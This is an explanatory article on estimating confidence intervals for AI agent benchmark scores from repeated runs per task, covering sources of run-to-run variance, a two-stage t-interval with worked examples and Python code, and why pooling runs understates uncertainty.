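# Confidence intervals for AI agent benchmarks run several times per task

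## Why the same agent gets different scores

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each, and usually publish only the percentage of tasks each agent solved. That score depends partly on luck. The same agent will solve a somewhat different set of tasks if it attempts them all again, and it would have scored differently on other tasks of the same kind. A confidence interval is a range around the score that indicates how much it could vary by chance. The interval is easy to calculate when an agent has attempted every task several times, and most of the difficulty is in knowing what varies.

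### An item and its runs

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problem reports that users filed on GitHub about popular Python projects. In one report, a user of Django, a framework for building websites, wanted to loop page by page over a Paginator, the class that splits a long list into pages. The agent has to change Django's code so that this works. The project's test suite then determines whether the agent succeeded. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, the tests that failed before the change must now pass, and those that already passed must still pass.

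The problem report and its tests make up one *item*, which other writers call a task, an instance, a question or an eval. The tests are the item's *grader*. A *run* is one complete attempt at an item, from the first instruction to the grader's verdict. Anthropic calls this a trial. The *harness* is the software that writes the model's prompts, offers it tools, carries out its commands and ends the session. A score depends on both the model and the harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34.9 percent in another.

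If an agent attempts the Django item ten times and passes four times, its *per-item pass rate* is 0.4. The *aggregate accuracy*, the figure on the leaderboard, is the mean of the pass rates over all items. With only one run per item, every pass rate is 0 or 1, so an item the agent always solves can look the same as one it solves half the time.

Items that an agent passes on some runs and fails on others can be common. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran one unchanged configuration five times over 32 items. Fifteen items passed every time, one failed every time, and the other sixteen had mixed results. The study used a mid-range model to bring out this instability, so the proportion of mixed items would probably be lower than half for an agent that finds nearly every item easy or nearly every item impossible.

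### Where two runs part

The most familiar cause is that the software running a language model deliberately picks its output at random. The model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next moves: looking up the order (probability 0.64), escalating the case (0.20), asking a question (0.14) and refusing the request (0.02). The agent therefore does something other than look up the order more than a third of the time. Lowering a setting called *temperature* makes the most probable choice even more likely. Halving it in this example raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.87. At temperature 0, the software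 always takes the most probable token.

Sampling different tokens often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which commands an agent runs. Each command's output is added to the model's context, so after an agent opens the wrong file, the model generates every later step from different text.

In practice, this variation persists even at temperature 0, which ought to remove it. In a 2025 test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 going on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

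Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions inside the model. The same request therefore produces very slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are almost tied for most likely, it can swap them, and everything after that point may differ.

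Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that, because repeating the same multiplication on the same chip with the same data gave identical results every time. The lab mainly blames changes in batch size. Its case is stronger, because when it rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers came out the same. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the effect to requests that share a batch.

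The effect on scores can be large on a small benchmark. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve was about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, and about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Calculating with more digits, by using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, brought both standard deviations close to zero.

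Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can now make its output deterministic, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent. People who use a model through a company's interface usually don't have this option. Even with determinism, the server would repeat the same attempt at each task, so rerunning the benchmark wouldn't show whether that attempt was lucky.

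Differences in the agent's environment can also change its score between runs. A command may finish just before a time limit in one run and just after it in the next, a web service may respond slowly, or a live database may have changed overnight. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits of its tasks for version 4.0. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, along with less noise in the measurements.

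An agent's score can vary widely between runs even when the environment is reset before each one. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same human-resources task three times, each time in office software reset to the same state. It earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. A reset fixes the starting data but not how fast pages load during the run, so their conclusion that the environment cannot be responsible goes a little far. Their explanation for the variation is still persuasive. A long task involves many choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step, and an agent that has spent fifty steps on a dead end may not have enough steps left to recover.

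### Sixty thousand trajectories

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all of this changes a benchmark score. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both the temperature the model's developers recommend and temperature 0, which makes twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on each of the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of a run).

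A single-run score uses one run of every item, and it is the kind most papers publish. Each configuration so has ten single-run scores. The table gives their mean and their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single-run score typically is from the mean.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
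| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The highest and lowest of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent at its recommended temperature. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

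Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more consistent. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairings and rose in the other four, though with ten scores apiece, none of those increases is large enough on its own to rule out chance. Temperature 0 also made one agent, DeepSWE-preview, score 11 points lower in one harness and 15 lower in the other, with about as much variation as before.

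Results on individual items vary more than a standard deviation of one or two points in the total suggests. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that five attempts would solve 52.9 percent of the items at least once and only 15.5 percent every time. The agent would therefore both pass and fail on about 37 percent of the items. The total stays fairly steady because items that flip from fail to pass largely cancel those that flip the other way. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their memory, shows this on 50 items, with seven configurations each run twice at temperature 0. In one typical pair of runs, the agent lost five items and gained two, so the total fell from 38 to 35, though another configuration's total rose from 17 to 25.

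The trajectories also show that runs diverge very early. In nano-agent at the recommended temperature, two runs on the same item had typically diverged by the fifth token for DeepSWE-preview and by the ninth for Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0 they diverged later, at tokens 56 and 32 respectively, but still within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

In two runs of the Django item at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about the Paginator class. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched inside one particular file, while the second searched the whole directory around it. The first found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and it failed. The second read more of the surrounding code, put the method in the right place and passed. This case shows that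 two runs can begin almost identically and still get different scores, but it can't show that the verb caused the failure, because the run could have gone wrong at any of hundreds of later tokens.

These figures may not carry over to stronger agents, because an agent that solves nearly everything has less room to vary. The highest mean in the table is below 64 percent, whereas Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that models had passed 80 percent on this benchmark. Swings will tend to be larger on benchmarks with far fewer than 500 items. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found large variation on a single task, in which six pairings of agent and model had 52 runs each to improve the same flight-delay predictor. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages, and comparisons based on three runs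 per pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard deviations in the table describe single-run scores. An average of ten such scores varies less than a single score because good and bad luck partly cancel. The *standard error* of an estimate, here the average, is the standard deviation it would show if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

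A *confidence interval* is a range around the average, calculated from the standard error. For this agent, the 95% interval extends a little more than two standard errors to either side of the 23.9 percent average, from about 22.9 to 24.9 percent. It estimates the average the agent would reach on these 500 items over an unlimited number of runs.

The 95 percent means that if many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between 22.9 and 24.9, but the true value is a fixed number, and this particular interval either contains it or doesn't. A probability for one particular interval needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. The interval also doesn't predict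 the next single-run score, since the ten scores used to calculate it ranged more widely, from 21.4 to 26.4.

*Coverage* is how often the intervals contain the true value. A 95% interval is meant to have 95% coverage, but if the method assumes something false about the data, coverage may be only 85%. The intervals from a single experiment can't reveal this, so statisticians check coverage by simulating data with a known true value and counting how often the intervals miss it.

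### Which items, and how the runs fell out

The interval from 22.9 to 24.9 accounts for random variation between runs but treats the 500 items as fixed. SWE-bench Verified could have included 500 other problem reports, some easier for this agent and some harder, and the agent's average would have been different.

Suppose an agent had no randomness. It would either always solve the Django item or never solve it, and likewise for every other item, so its score on the benchmark would be exactly the same each time. It would still get a different score on 500 new items of the same kind. More runs per item reduce the effect of randomness between runs, but only more items reduce the effect of which items were chosen.

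Accounting for chance in the choice of tasks can change whether the gaps between agents on a leaderboard are meaningful. The forum post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compared agents in neighbouring places on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 89 tasks and at least five runs of each. When the tasks were treated as a sample from a larger set, the gap was small enough to be noise in 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs.

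## The calculation, from repeated runs to a t interval

A fairly short calculation accounts for chance in both the runs and the selection of benchmark items. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a benchmark of 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of which genes are active in which parts of a tissue. In each problem, the agent receives real laboratory data and must carry out one step of an analysis, such as identifying a type of cell, and a program checks its answer. The researchers, from the company LatchBio, ran every agent three times on every problem.

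### Two stages

Suppose a benchmark has n items and the agent attempts each of them K times. Call the number of passing runs on item i cᵢ. The first stage turns the runs of each item into one number, the per-item pass rate:

pᵢ = cᵢ / K

With three runs, a pass rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The second stage uses only these n pass rates. Their mean is the aggregate accuracy μ̂, where the hat marks an estimate of the unknown true value μ.

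μ̂ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The sample variance, s², measures how widely the pass rates spread around that mean:

s² = [(p₁ − μ̂)² + (p₂ − μ̂)² + … + (pₙ − μ̂)²] / (n − 1)

There are n terms in the sum, so dividing by n might seem more natural. But μ̂ comes from the same items, and any set of numbers lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, which makes the sum slightly too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 makes up for this. The square root of s² is s, the standard deviation of the pass rates, and the standard error of the mean follows from it:

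SE = s / √n

The 95% interval is then

μ̂ ± t(0.975, n − 1) × SE

where t(0.975, n − 1) is a multiplier from a standard table, close to 2 for most benchmarks. For the model Opus-4.5, the best in the main SpatialBench comparison, the result was 38.4 percent with an interval from 31.3 to 45.4.

The interval accounts for the randomness of the runs, even though K drops out after the first stage, because that randomness affects the pass rates. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that two tasks on which an agent has exactly the same chance of success can still show different pass rates after a few attempts. The spread among the observed rates therefore comes partly from real differences between tasks and partly from the runs, and s² includes both, so there is no need to separate them.

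### What the t distribution corrects for

If we knew the true standard deviation of pass rates over all items of this kind, the multiplier for a 95% interval would be 1.96, from the normal distribution (the bell curve). In practice we estimate that standard deviation with s, which also varies by chance. If the seven items happen to have unusually similar pass rates, s will be too small and the interval too short.

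Student's t distribution allows for this. It describes how far a sample mean tends to land from the true mean, measured in estimated standard errors. Its tails are thicker than those of the normal distribution because the estimated standard error is occasionally much too small. Its shape depends on the *degrees of freedom*, here n − 1. The value t(0.975, n − 1) has 2.5 percent of the distribution above it. Another 2.5 percent lies below −t(0.975, n − 1), so 95 percent lies between the two.

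| Items (n) | Example | Multiplier | Widening compared with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | SpatialBench's data-normalization problems | 2.447 | 25% |
| 20 | SpatialBench's quality-control problems | 2.093 | 7% |
| 106 | All of EpiBench | 1.983 | 1% |
| 146 | All of SpatialBench | 1.976 | 1% |

The t correction hardly matters for a whole benchmark, but it does for seven items. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives 1.943 as the multiplier for a 90% interval with six degrees of freedom, so an interval calculated with 1.96 on seven items and reported as 95% would have only about 90% coverage.

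Even that figure assumes that the pass rates are normally distributed, which they aren't. With three runs per item, a pass rate can take only four values, and most tend to be 0 or 1. The method still works on a large benchmark because the mean of many independent values is close to normally distributed even when the values are not. The approximation is good with 106 items and a score near the middle of the scale, but there is much less reason to trust it with seven items, even when using the t multiplier.

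### An example with 106 items

In *EpiBench*, Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on epigenomics, the study of the chemical marks and DNA packaging that affect which genes are active. They ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on each of 106 problems. GPT-5.5 in the Pi harness scored highest, passing 143 of 318 runs. The published results include everything needed to redo the calculation.

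The results give the number of items that the agent passed at least once (58), at least twice (49) and all three times (36). Subtracting neighbouring figures shows that it passed 9 items exactly once and 13 exactly twice, and never passed the remaining 48. The three published figures add up to the total number of passes, 143, as they should, because they count each item once for every time the agent passed it.

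The mean pass rate is 143/318, or 0.4497. To calculate the variance, we square each group's distance from that mean and multiply the result by the number of items in the group.

| Runs passed | Items | Pass rate | Distance from mean | Squared distance × items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 36 | 1.000 | +0.550 | 10.90 |
| 2 of 3 | 13 | 0.667 | +0.217 | 0.61 |
| 1 of 3 | 9 | 0.333 | −0.116 | 0.12 |
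| 0 of 3 | 48 | 0.000 | −0.450 | 9.71 |
| Total | 106 | | | 21.34 |

Dividing 21.34 by 105 gives a variance of 0.2033, and its square root is s = 0.451. The standard error is 0.451 / √106 = 0.0438, or 4.38 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.983 gives a margin of 8.7 points, so the interval around 45.0 percent runs from 36.3 to 53.7 percent. Muralidharan and colleagues published the same interval.

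About 97 percent of the total comes from the 84 items on which the three runs agreed. As a result, when two agents have the same score, the one with more consistent results gets the wider interval. In the EpiBench results, Claude Opus 4.8 Max and GPT-5.4, both in Pi, each passed 124 of 318 runs, but the interval is 30.2 to 47.8 for Claude and 31.0 to 47.0 for GPT-5.4. Claude passed 35 items on every run and 57 on none, while GPT-5.4 passed 23 on every run and 51 on none, so GPT-5.4 had more items with mixed results. The wider interval for Claude is reasonable if the interval accounts for the choice of items, because the score of an agent that either always or never solves a problem depends heavily on which problems it was given.

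In Python the whole calculation takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy import stats

passes = np.repeat([3, 2, 1, 0], [36, 13, 9, 48])  # one entry per item
runs = 3

p = passes / runs                    # stage 1: per-item pass rates
n = len(p)                           # stage 2: n is items, not runs
mean = p.mean()
se = p.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)      # ddof=1 divides by n - 1
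t = stats.t.ppf(0.975, n - 1)

print(mean, mean - t * se, mean + t * se)   # about 0.450, 0.363, 0.537
```

Two details are easy to get wrong. NumPy's standard deviation divides by n instead of n − 1 unless the code sets `ddof=1`. Dividing by n shortens the interval by about 7 percent at seven items but makes no visible difference at 106. For a 95% interval, the argument to the t quantile function is 0.975, because passing 0.95 gives a 90% interval.

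Many publications report only a score and the number of items. That is still enough for an upper limit on the standard error. Every pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so its square can't be larger than the pass rate itself, and it follows that the standard error is at most about

√(μ̂ × (1 − μ̂) / n)

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses this limit for a benchmark of 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets. The best model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3 percent of attempts, with a standard error of at most 5.8 points, so a 95% interval would extend at most 11.6 points either way. The limit is often close to the actual standard error. For GPT-5.5 on EpiBench, the limit is 4.8 points and the standard error calculated from the item counts is 4.4. The two are equal when every item's pass rate is 0 or 1, as with a single run per item.

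### When items have different numbers of runs

EpiBench's score of 45.0 percent is both the mean of 106 pass rates and the share of all 318 runs that passed. The two always agree when every item has the same number of runs, because dividing each item's passes by K and then averaging over n items is the same as dividing all the passes by n × K:

(c₁/K + c₂/K + … + cₙ/K) / n = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (n × K)

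Milletarì and Kundu make the same observation and add that the standard error still depends on whether the calculation groups runs by task or treats every run as a separate task.

When items have unequal numbers of runs, the mean of the items' pass rates can differ from the share of all runs that passed. Suppose the researchers had dropped one of GPT-5.5's runs on each of the 48 EpiBench items it never passed, perhaps because hard problems more often ran out of time. Its pass rate on each of those items would still be 0, so the mean of the pass rates would stay at 45.0 percent. But the share of runs passed would rise to 143 of 270, or 53.0 percent. The share of runs gives more weight to items with more runs, which here are the easier ones.

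In the GDP.xlsx benchmark, Garre and colleagues ran each task five times but excluded attempts that ended in an error, such as a 60-minute timeout or a failure at the model's provider. Some tasks therefore have fewer than five scored attempts. The researchers calculated the pass rate within each task first and then gave every task equal weight, so the excluded attempts don't change how much each task counts.

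Published totals are sometimes not enough to work out the size of the effect. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 21 long problems about single-cell data. The model Kimi K2P6 completed 60 of its 63 planned runs and passed three of them, each on a different problem. Its published score, 5.0 percent, is the share of completed runs that passed. The mean of the per-problem pass rates would be 4.8 percent if the lost runs all belonged to problems it never solved and each of those problems kept at least one run. It would be 7.1 percent if each of the three solved problems had lost one run.

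When items have different numbers of runs, the formula for the interval stays the same, except that each item's pass count is divided by its own number of runs, Kᵢ. In the code, `runs` becomes a list with one entry per item. A pass rate from two runs is noisier than one from five, but the usual formula still works. If the pass rates are independent and have the same expected value, with variances v₁ to vₙ, the variance of their mean is (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n², and s²/n equals this on average even if the variances differ.

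Giving the noisier items less weight can narrow the interval slightly, but the score would no longer be an equal-weight average over the benchmark's items, and it could end up weighted toward the easy ones, as in the EpiBench example. Equal weights are usually better, though they can't help with an item that has lost all its runs, and they don't remove the bias that arises when the dropped runs would mostly have failed.

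### Steps, time and cost

The same two stages work for any number recorded on each run. Workman and colleagues also report how many steps, seconds and dollars an agent used, where a step is one call to the model and any tool calls that follow. They average each quantity over an item's three runs, then compute a t interval from the 146 averages. For dollars, the list `p` in the code would hold each item's average cost.

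A t interval is less trustworthy for steps or costs than for pass rates, because a pass rate can't exceed 1 but one difficult problem can cost a hundred times as much as a typical one. In SpatialBench, Grok-4 took 9.9 steps per problem on average, with an interval from 7.7 to 12.1. The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 13.5 steps. If a quantity can't be negative and its standard deviation is larger than its mean, its distribution must have a long tail of high values. Grok-4's costs are even more lopsided, with a mean of 4.8 cents and a standard deviation of roughly 11 cents.

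Suppose one problem in fifty costs an agent $2 and all the others cost 2 cents, so that the true mean is about 6 cents. A benchmark of 20 such problems has a two-in-three chance of containing no expensive one. Every problem then costs exactly 2 cents, s is zero, and the "95% interval" is the single value of 2 cents. With 146 problems, the chance of having no expensive one is still about 5 percent, which is the entire error rate that a 95% interval allows. When the interval misses the true mean, it tends to be too low, because a sample with too few expensive problems has both a mean that is too low and a standard error that is too small. For anyone setting a budget, this is worse than an interval that is too high.

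Keeping or dropping a few extreme runs can matter as much as the formula. Workman and colleagues count 119 runs that reached the limit of 100 steps, all by the two Grok models. Those runs alone would total 11,900 steps, but the published averages imply only about 8,700 steps for all runs by both models. The averages probably exclude many of the longest runs, unless the 119 include runs from outside the main comparison.

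Medians are steadier than means, and Muralidharan and colleagues use the median when they plot running time against pass rate. But estimating a total bill requires the mean, since the bill for a thousand tasks is a thousand times the mean cost. For costs as uneven as Grok-4's, it makes sense to publish the individual values, or at least the median and maximum, alongside the interval.

### Where the calculation is in use

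LatchBio has used this method for several later benchmarks. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 394 problems about gene activity in single cells, again with three runs of each and equal weight for every problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 52.8 percent, with an interval from 48.3 to 57.2. The paper doesn't report how many problems the model passed once, twice or three times, so the interval can't be recalculated exactly. Its size is plausible, though, because it extends about 4.5 points either way, just under the maximum of 4.9 for 394 problems. Treating all 1,182 runs as separate observations would have given an interval extending only 2.8 points either way.

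Muralidharan and colleagues published EpiBench in June 2026 and cite SpatialBench as the source of their method. Le, Ramasamy and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *TxBench-PP* for 100 problems from early drug research. They also average cost, running time and steps within each problem first, as SpatialBench did. In their results, Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi passed 41 problems three times, 24 twice, 7 once and 28 never. As a second check on the arithmetic, applying the two stages to these counts gives 59.3 percent and an interval from 51.1 to 67.6, which matches the published figures.

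These four benchmarks all come from one company, so they don't show that the field has settled on the method. GDP.xlsx, from the data company Surge AI, also weights tasks equally and bases its standard error on the number of tasks, but it doesn't use a t interval.

LatchBio has also used Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) computed them from each agent's 72 runs on the 24 problems of SpatialBench-Long. The intervals for scBench-Long were computed the same way, from 63 runs per agent. The reason may be that the scores are very low. Grok 4.3 passed one of its 63 runs on scBench-Long, and a t interval for that score would begin below zero.

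A Wilson interval can't do that, but when applied to individual runs it is narrower than the two-stage interval. Claude Opus 4.8 in the harness Claude Code passed 16 of 63 runs on scBench-Long. Diks and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 16.3 to 37.3 percent for this result, while the two-stage calculation gives 8.8 to 42.0 percent. In a note to the SpatialBench-Long results, Diks and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals ignore which runs belong to the same problem.

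## Why items, not runs, are counted as observations

GPT-5.5 was run on EpiBench 318 times, three times per problem, but its standard error is calculated by dividing by the square root of 106, the number of problems. Muralidharan and colleagues explain that repeated attempts at the same problem "are not independent samples of the benchmark". Although an agent normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, the three runs share a problem. If the benchmark happens to include an easy problem, all three runs will probably pass, and the problem will raise the score by about as much as it would have with a single run.

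### Two sources of variance

Let θᵢ be the agent's true success probability on item i, meaning the pass rate it would reach over unlimited runs. Some items are harder than others, so θᵢ varies, and its variance across the population of items is the *between-item variance*, τ².

Chance also affects each run on a fixed item. The result of a run that passes with probability θᵢ has variance θᵢ(1 − θᵢ). This variance is zero for an item the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 for an item it solves half the time. Its average over the population of items is the *within-item variance*, q.

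The law of total variance combines the two. When a result depends on which group it comes from and also on chance within the group, its variance is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups. Here each item is a group. For the observed pass rate pᵢ from K runs, this gives

Var(pᵢ) = τ² + q/K

Averaging K runs divides the within-item part by K. It does nothing to τ², because all the runs on an item have the same θᵢ. The aggregate accuracy μ̂ is the mean of n such pass rates, and if the items are independent, its variance is 1/n of the variance of one pass rate:

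Var(μ̂) = (τ² + q/K) / n

Miller (2024) applied this decomposition to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu derived it for agents. The decomposition requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of θᵢ. A larger n reduces both parts of the variance.

With one run per item, the numerator τ² + q always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the true mean. The score therefore determines the total variance of a single run, but not how that total divides between τ² and q. Two agents that both score 50 percent each have a total variance of 0.25. If one always solves the same half of the items and never solves the rest, all of its variance is τ² and reruns don't help. If the other has a 50 percent chance on every item, all of its variance is q and reruns help as much as new items would.

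### What happens when the runs are pooled

A *pooled interval* treats all n × K runs as independent observations. It uses the textbook variance of a proportion, μ(1 − μ)/(nK). Since μ(1 − μ) is τ² + q, the comparison with the correct variance is simple:

pooled: τ²/(nK) + q/(nK)

correct: τ²/n + q/(nK)

Pooling divides the between-item variance by K, as if every run had used a new item. For GPT-5.5 on EpiBench, the pooled interval would be 45.0 percent ± 5.5 points, whereas the correct interval is ± 8.7 points. Muralidharan and colleagues could have expected a margin of 5.5 points if they had run 318 different items once each.

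The pooled interval would be right only if τ² were zero, so that GPT-5.5 had the same 45 percent chance on every problem. The results rule that out:

| Runs passed | Items observed | Items expected if every chance were 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 36 | 10 |
| 2 of 3 | 13 | 35 |
| 1 of 3 | 9 | 43 |
| 0 of 3 | 48 | 18 |

Ecologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Someone who measures 50 leaves on each of four oaks has 200 measurements but knows about only four trees. Measuring more leaves on those oaks gives a better average for each tree but no information about the rest of the forest.

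Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the error in a simulation. They drew the true success probabilities of 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1, then simulated repeated runs of each. With 20 runs per task, the mean was 0.4825. The standard error was 0.073 when they calculated it from the tasks and 0.025 when they pooled the runs, so the pooled interval was about a third as wide as it should have been. At 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error would be about 0.011, and it would keep falling toward zero as runs were added, but the true standard error for 20 tasks of this kind can't fall below about 0.065.

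An interval that is too narrow misses the true value too often. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five runs each on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. For each of three models, they then simulated 1,000 benchmarks of the same size, using variances matched to that model's results. The pooled 95% interval contained the true mean in only 60, 67 and 72 percent of the simulations, respectively. Intervals calculated from the per-item pass rates, with the normal multiplier, contained it in 93 to 95 percent.

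Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that pooling individual trials violates the independence assumption, but they print a standard-error formula that pools them. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 44.2 percent on the 26 hardest questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. The printed formula would give a margin of 2.4 points, but their published interval extends 16 points either way, which matches a t interval over 26 items. They seem to have calculated the interval correctly and printed the wrong formula.

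For someone who cares only about these particular items, pooling instead makes the interval too wide. If the 106 EpiBench problems are fixed, τ² drops out and the variance is q/(nK), which gives a margin of about 2.9 points. The pooled margin of 5.5 is almost twice as wide as it should be. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on their programming problems, where the pooled interval for a typical model was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the existing ones.

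### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Two runs on the same EpiBench problem usually have the same result. When one of GPT-5.5's runs passed, another run on that problem passed 85 percent of the time. When one failed, another passed only 13 percent of the time. For pass-or-fail results, the difference between those two proportions, 0.72, is the *intraclass correlation*. It is also the between-item share of the total variance:

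intraclass correlation = τ² / (τ² + q)

At 0, one run's result says nothing about the next run on the same item. At 1, all runs on an item agree.

Dividing the correct variance by the pooled variance gives the *design effect*, the factor by which pooling understates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × intraclass correlation

If the correlation between runs of the same item is 0, the design effect is 1 and pooling the runs does not make the confidence interval too narrow. If the correlation is 1, the design effect is K, so K runs of an item give no more information than one.

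Calculating these figures requires separate estimates of q and τ². The obvious estimate of q is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but this is too small, for the same reason that a sample variance divided by n would be. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects it. In the EpiBench results, only the 22 items with mixed results contribute. Each has a pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of 2/9, which the correction of 3/2 raises to 1/3, so

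q ≈ (22 × 1/3) / 106 = 0.069

The variance of the pass rates, s², was 0.2033. It estimates τ² + q/K, so subtracting q/K leaves the between-item part:

τ² ≈ 0.2033 − 0.069/3 = 0.180

The intraclass correlation is then 0.180/0.249, or 0.72, and the design effect is about 2.4. GPT-5.5's 318 runs give as much information about its accuracy on problems of this kind as 130 independent runs would. Without the K/(K − 1) correction, the correlation would have been 0.80.

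These lines continue the earlier Python example:

```python
q = (p * (1 - p)).mean() * runs / (runs - 1)   # within-item variance
tau2 = p.var(ddof=1) - q / runs                # between-item variance
icc = tau2 / (tau2 + q)
design_effect = 1 + (runs - 1) * icc

print(q, tau2, icc, design_effect)   # about 0.069, 0.180, 0.72, 2.4
```

The code needs at least two runs per item, whereas the t interval works with one. The estimate of τ² can come out slightly negative if the items barely differ, and is then usually set to zero.

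### What a low correlation means

Intraclass correlations differ a lot between benchmarks and agents. On the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Mustahsan and colleagues, with 64 runs per question, found 0.50 to 0.74 for eight models on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, they compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The within-item variances in this table follow from their published correlations and between-item variances:

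| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | Between items (τ²) | Within items (q) | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.66 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

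The correlation is useful for planning an evaluation, but q is a better measure of how consistent an agent is. Mustahsan and colleagues use the correlation to measure consistency, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. Their Level 3 results are a good reason to doubt this. GPT-5's correlation there is twice GPT-4o's, which they interpret as greater consistency, but GPT-5's results on a fixed question vary more than twice as much, with a q of 0.094 compared with 0.044. GPT-4o's correlation is low because it fails nearly every question, so its results differ little between questions and τ² is small.

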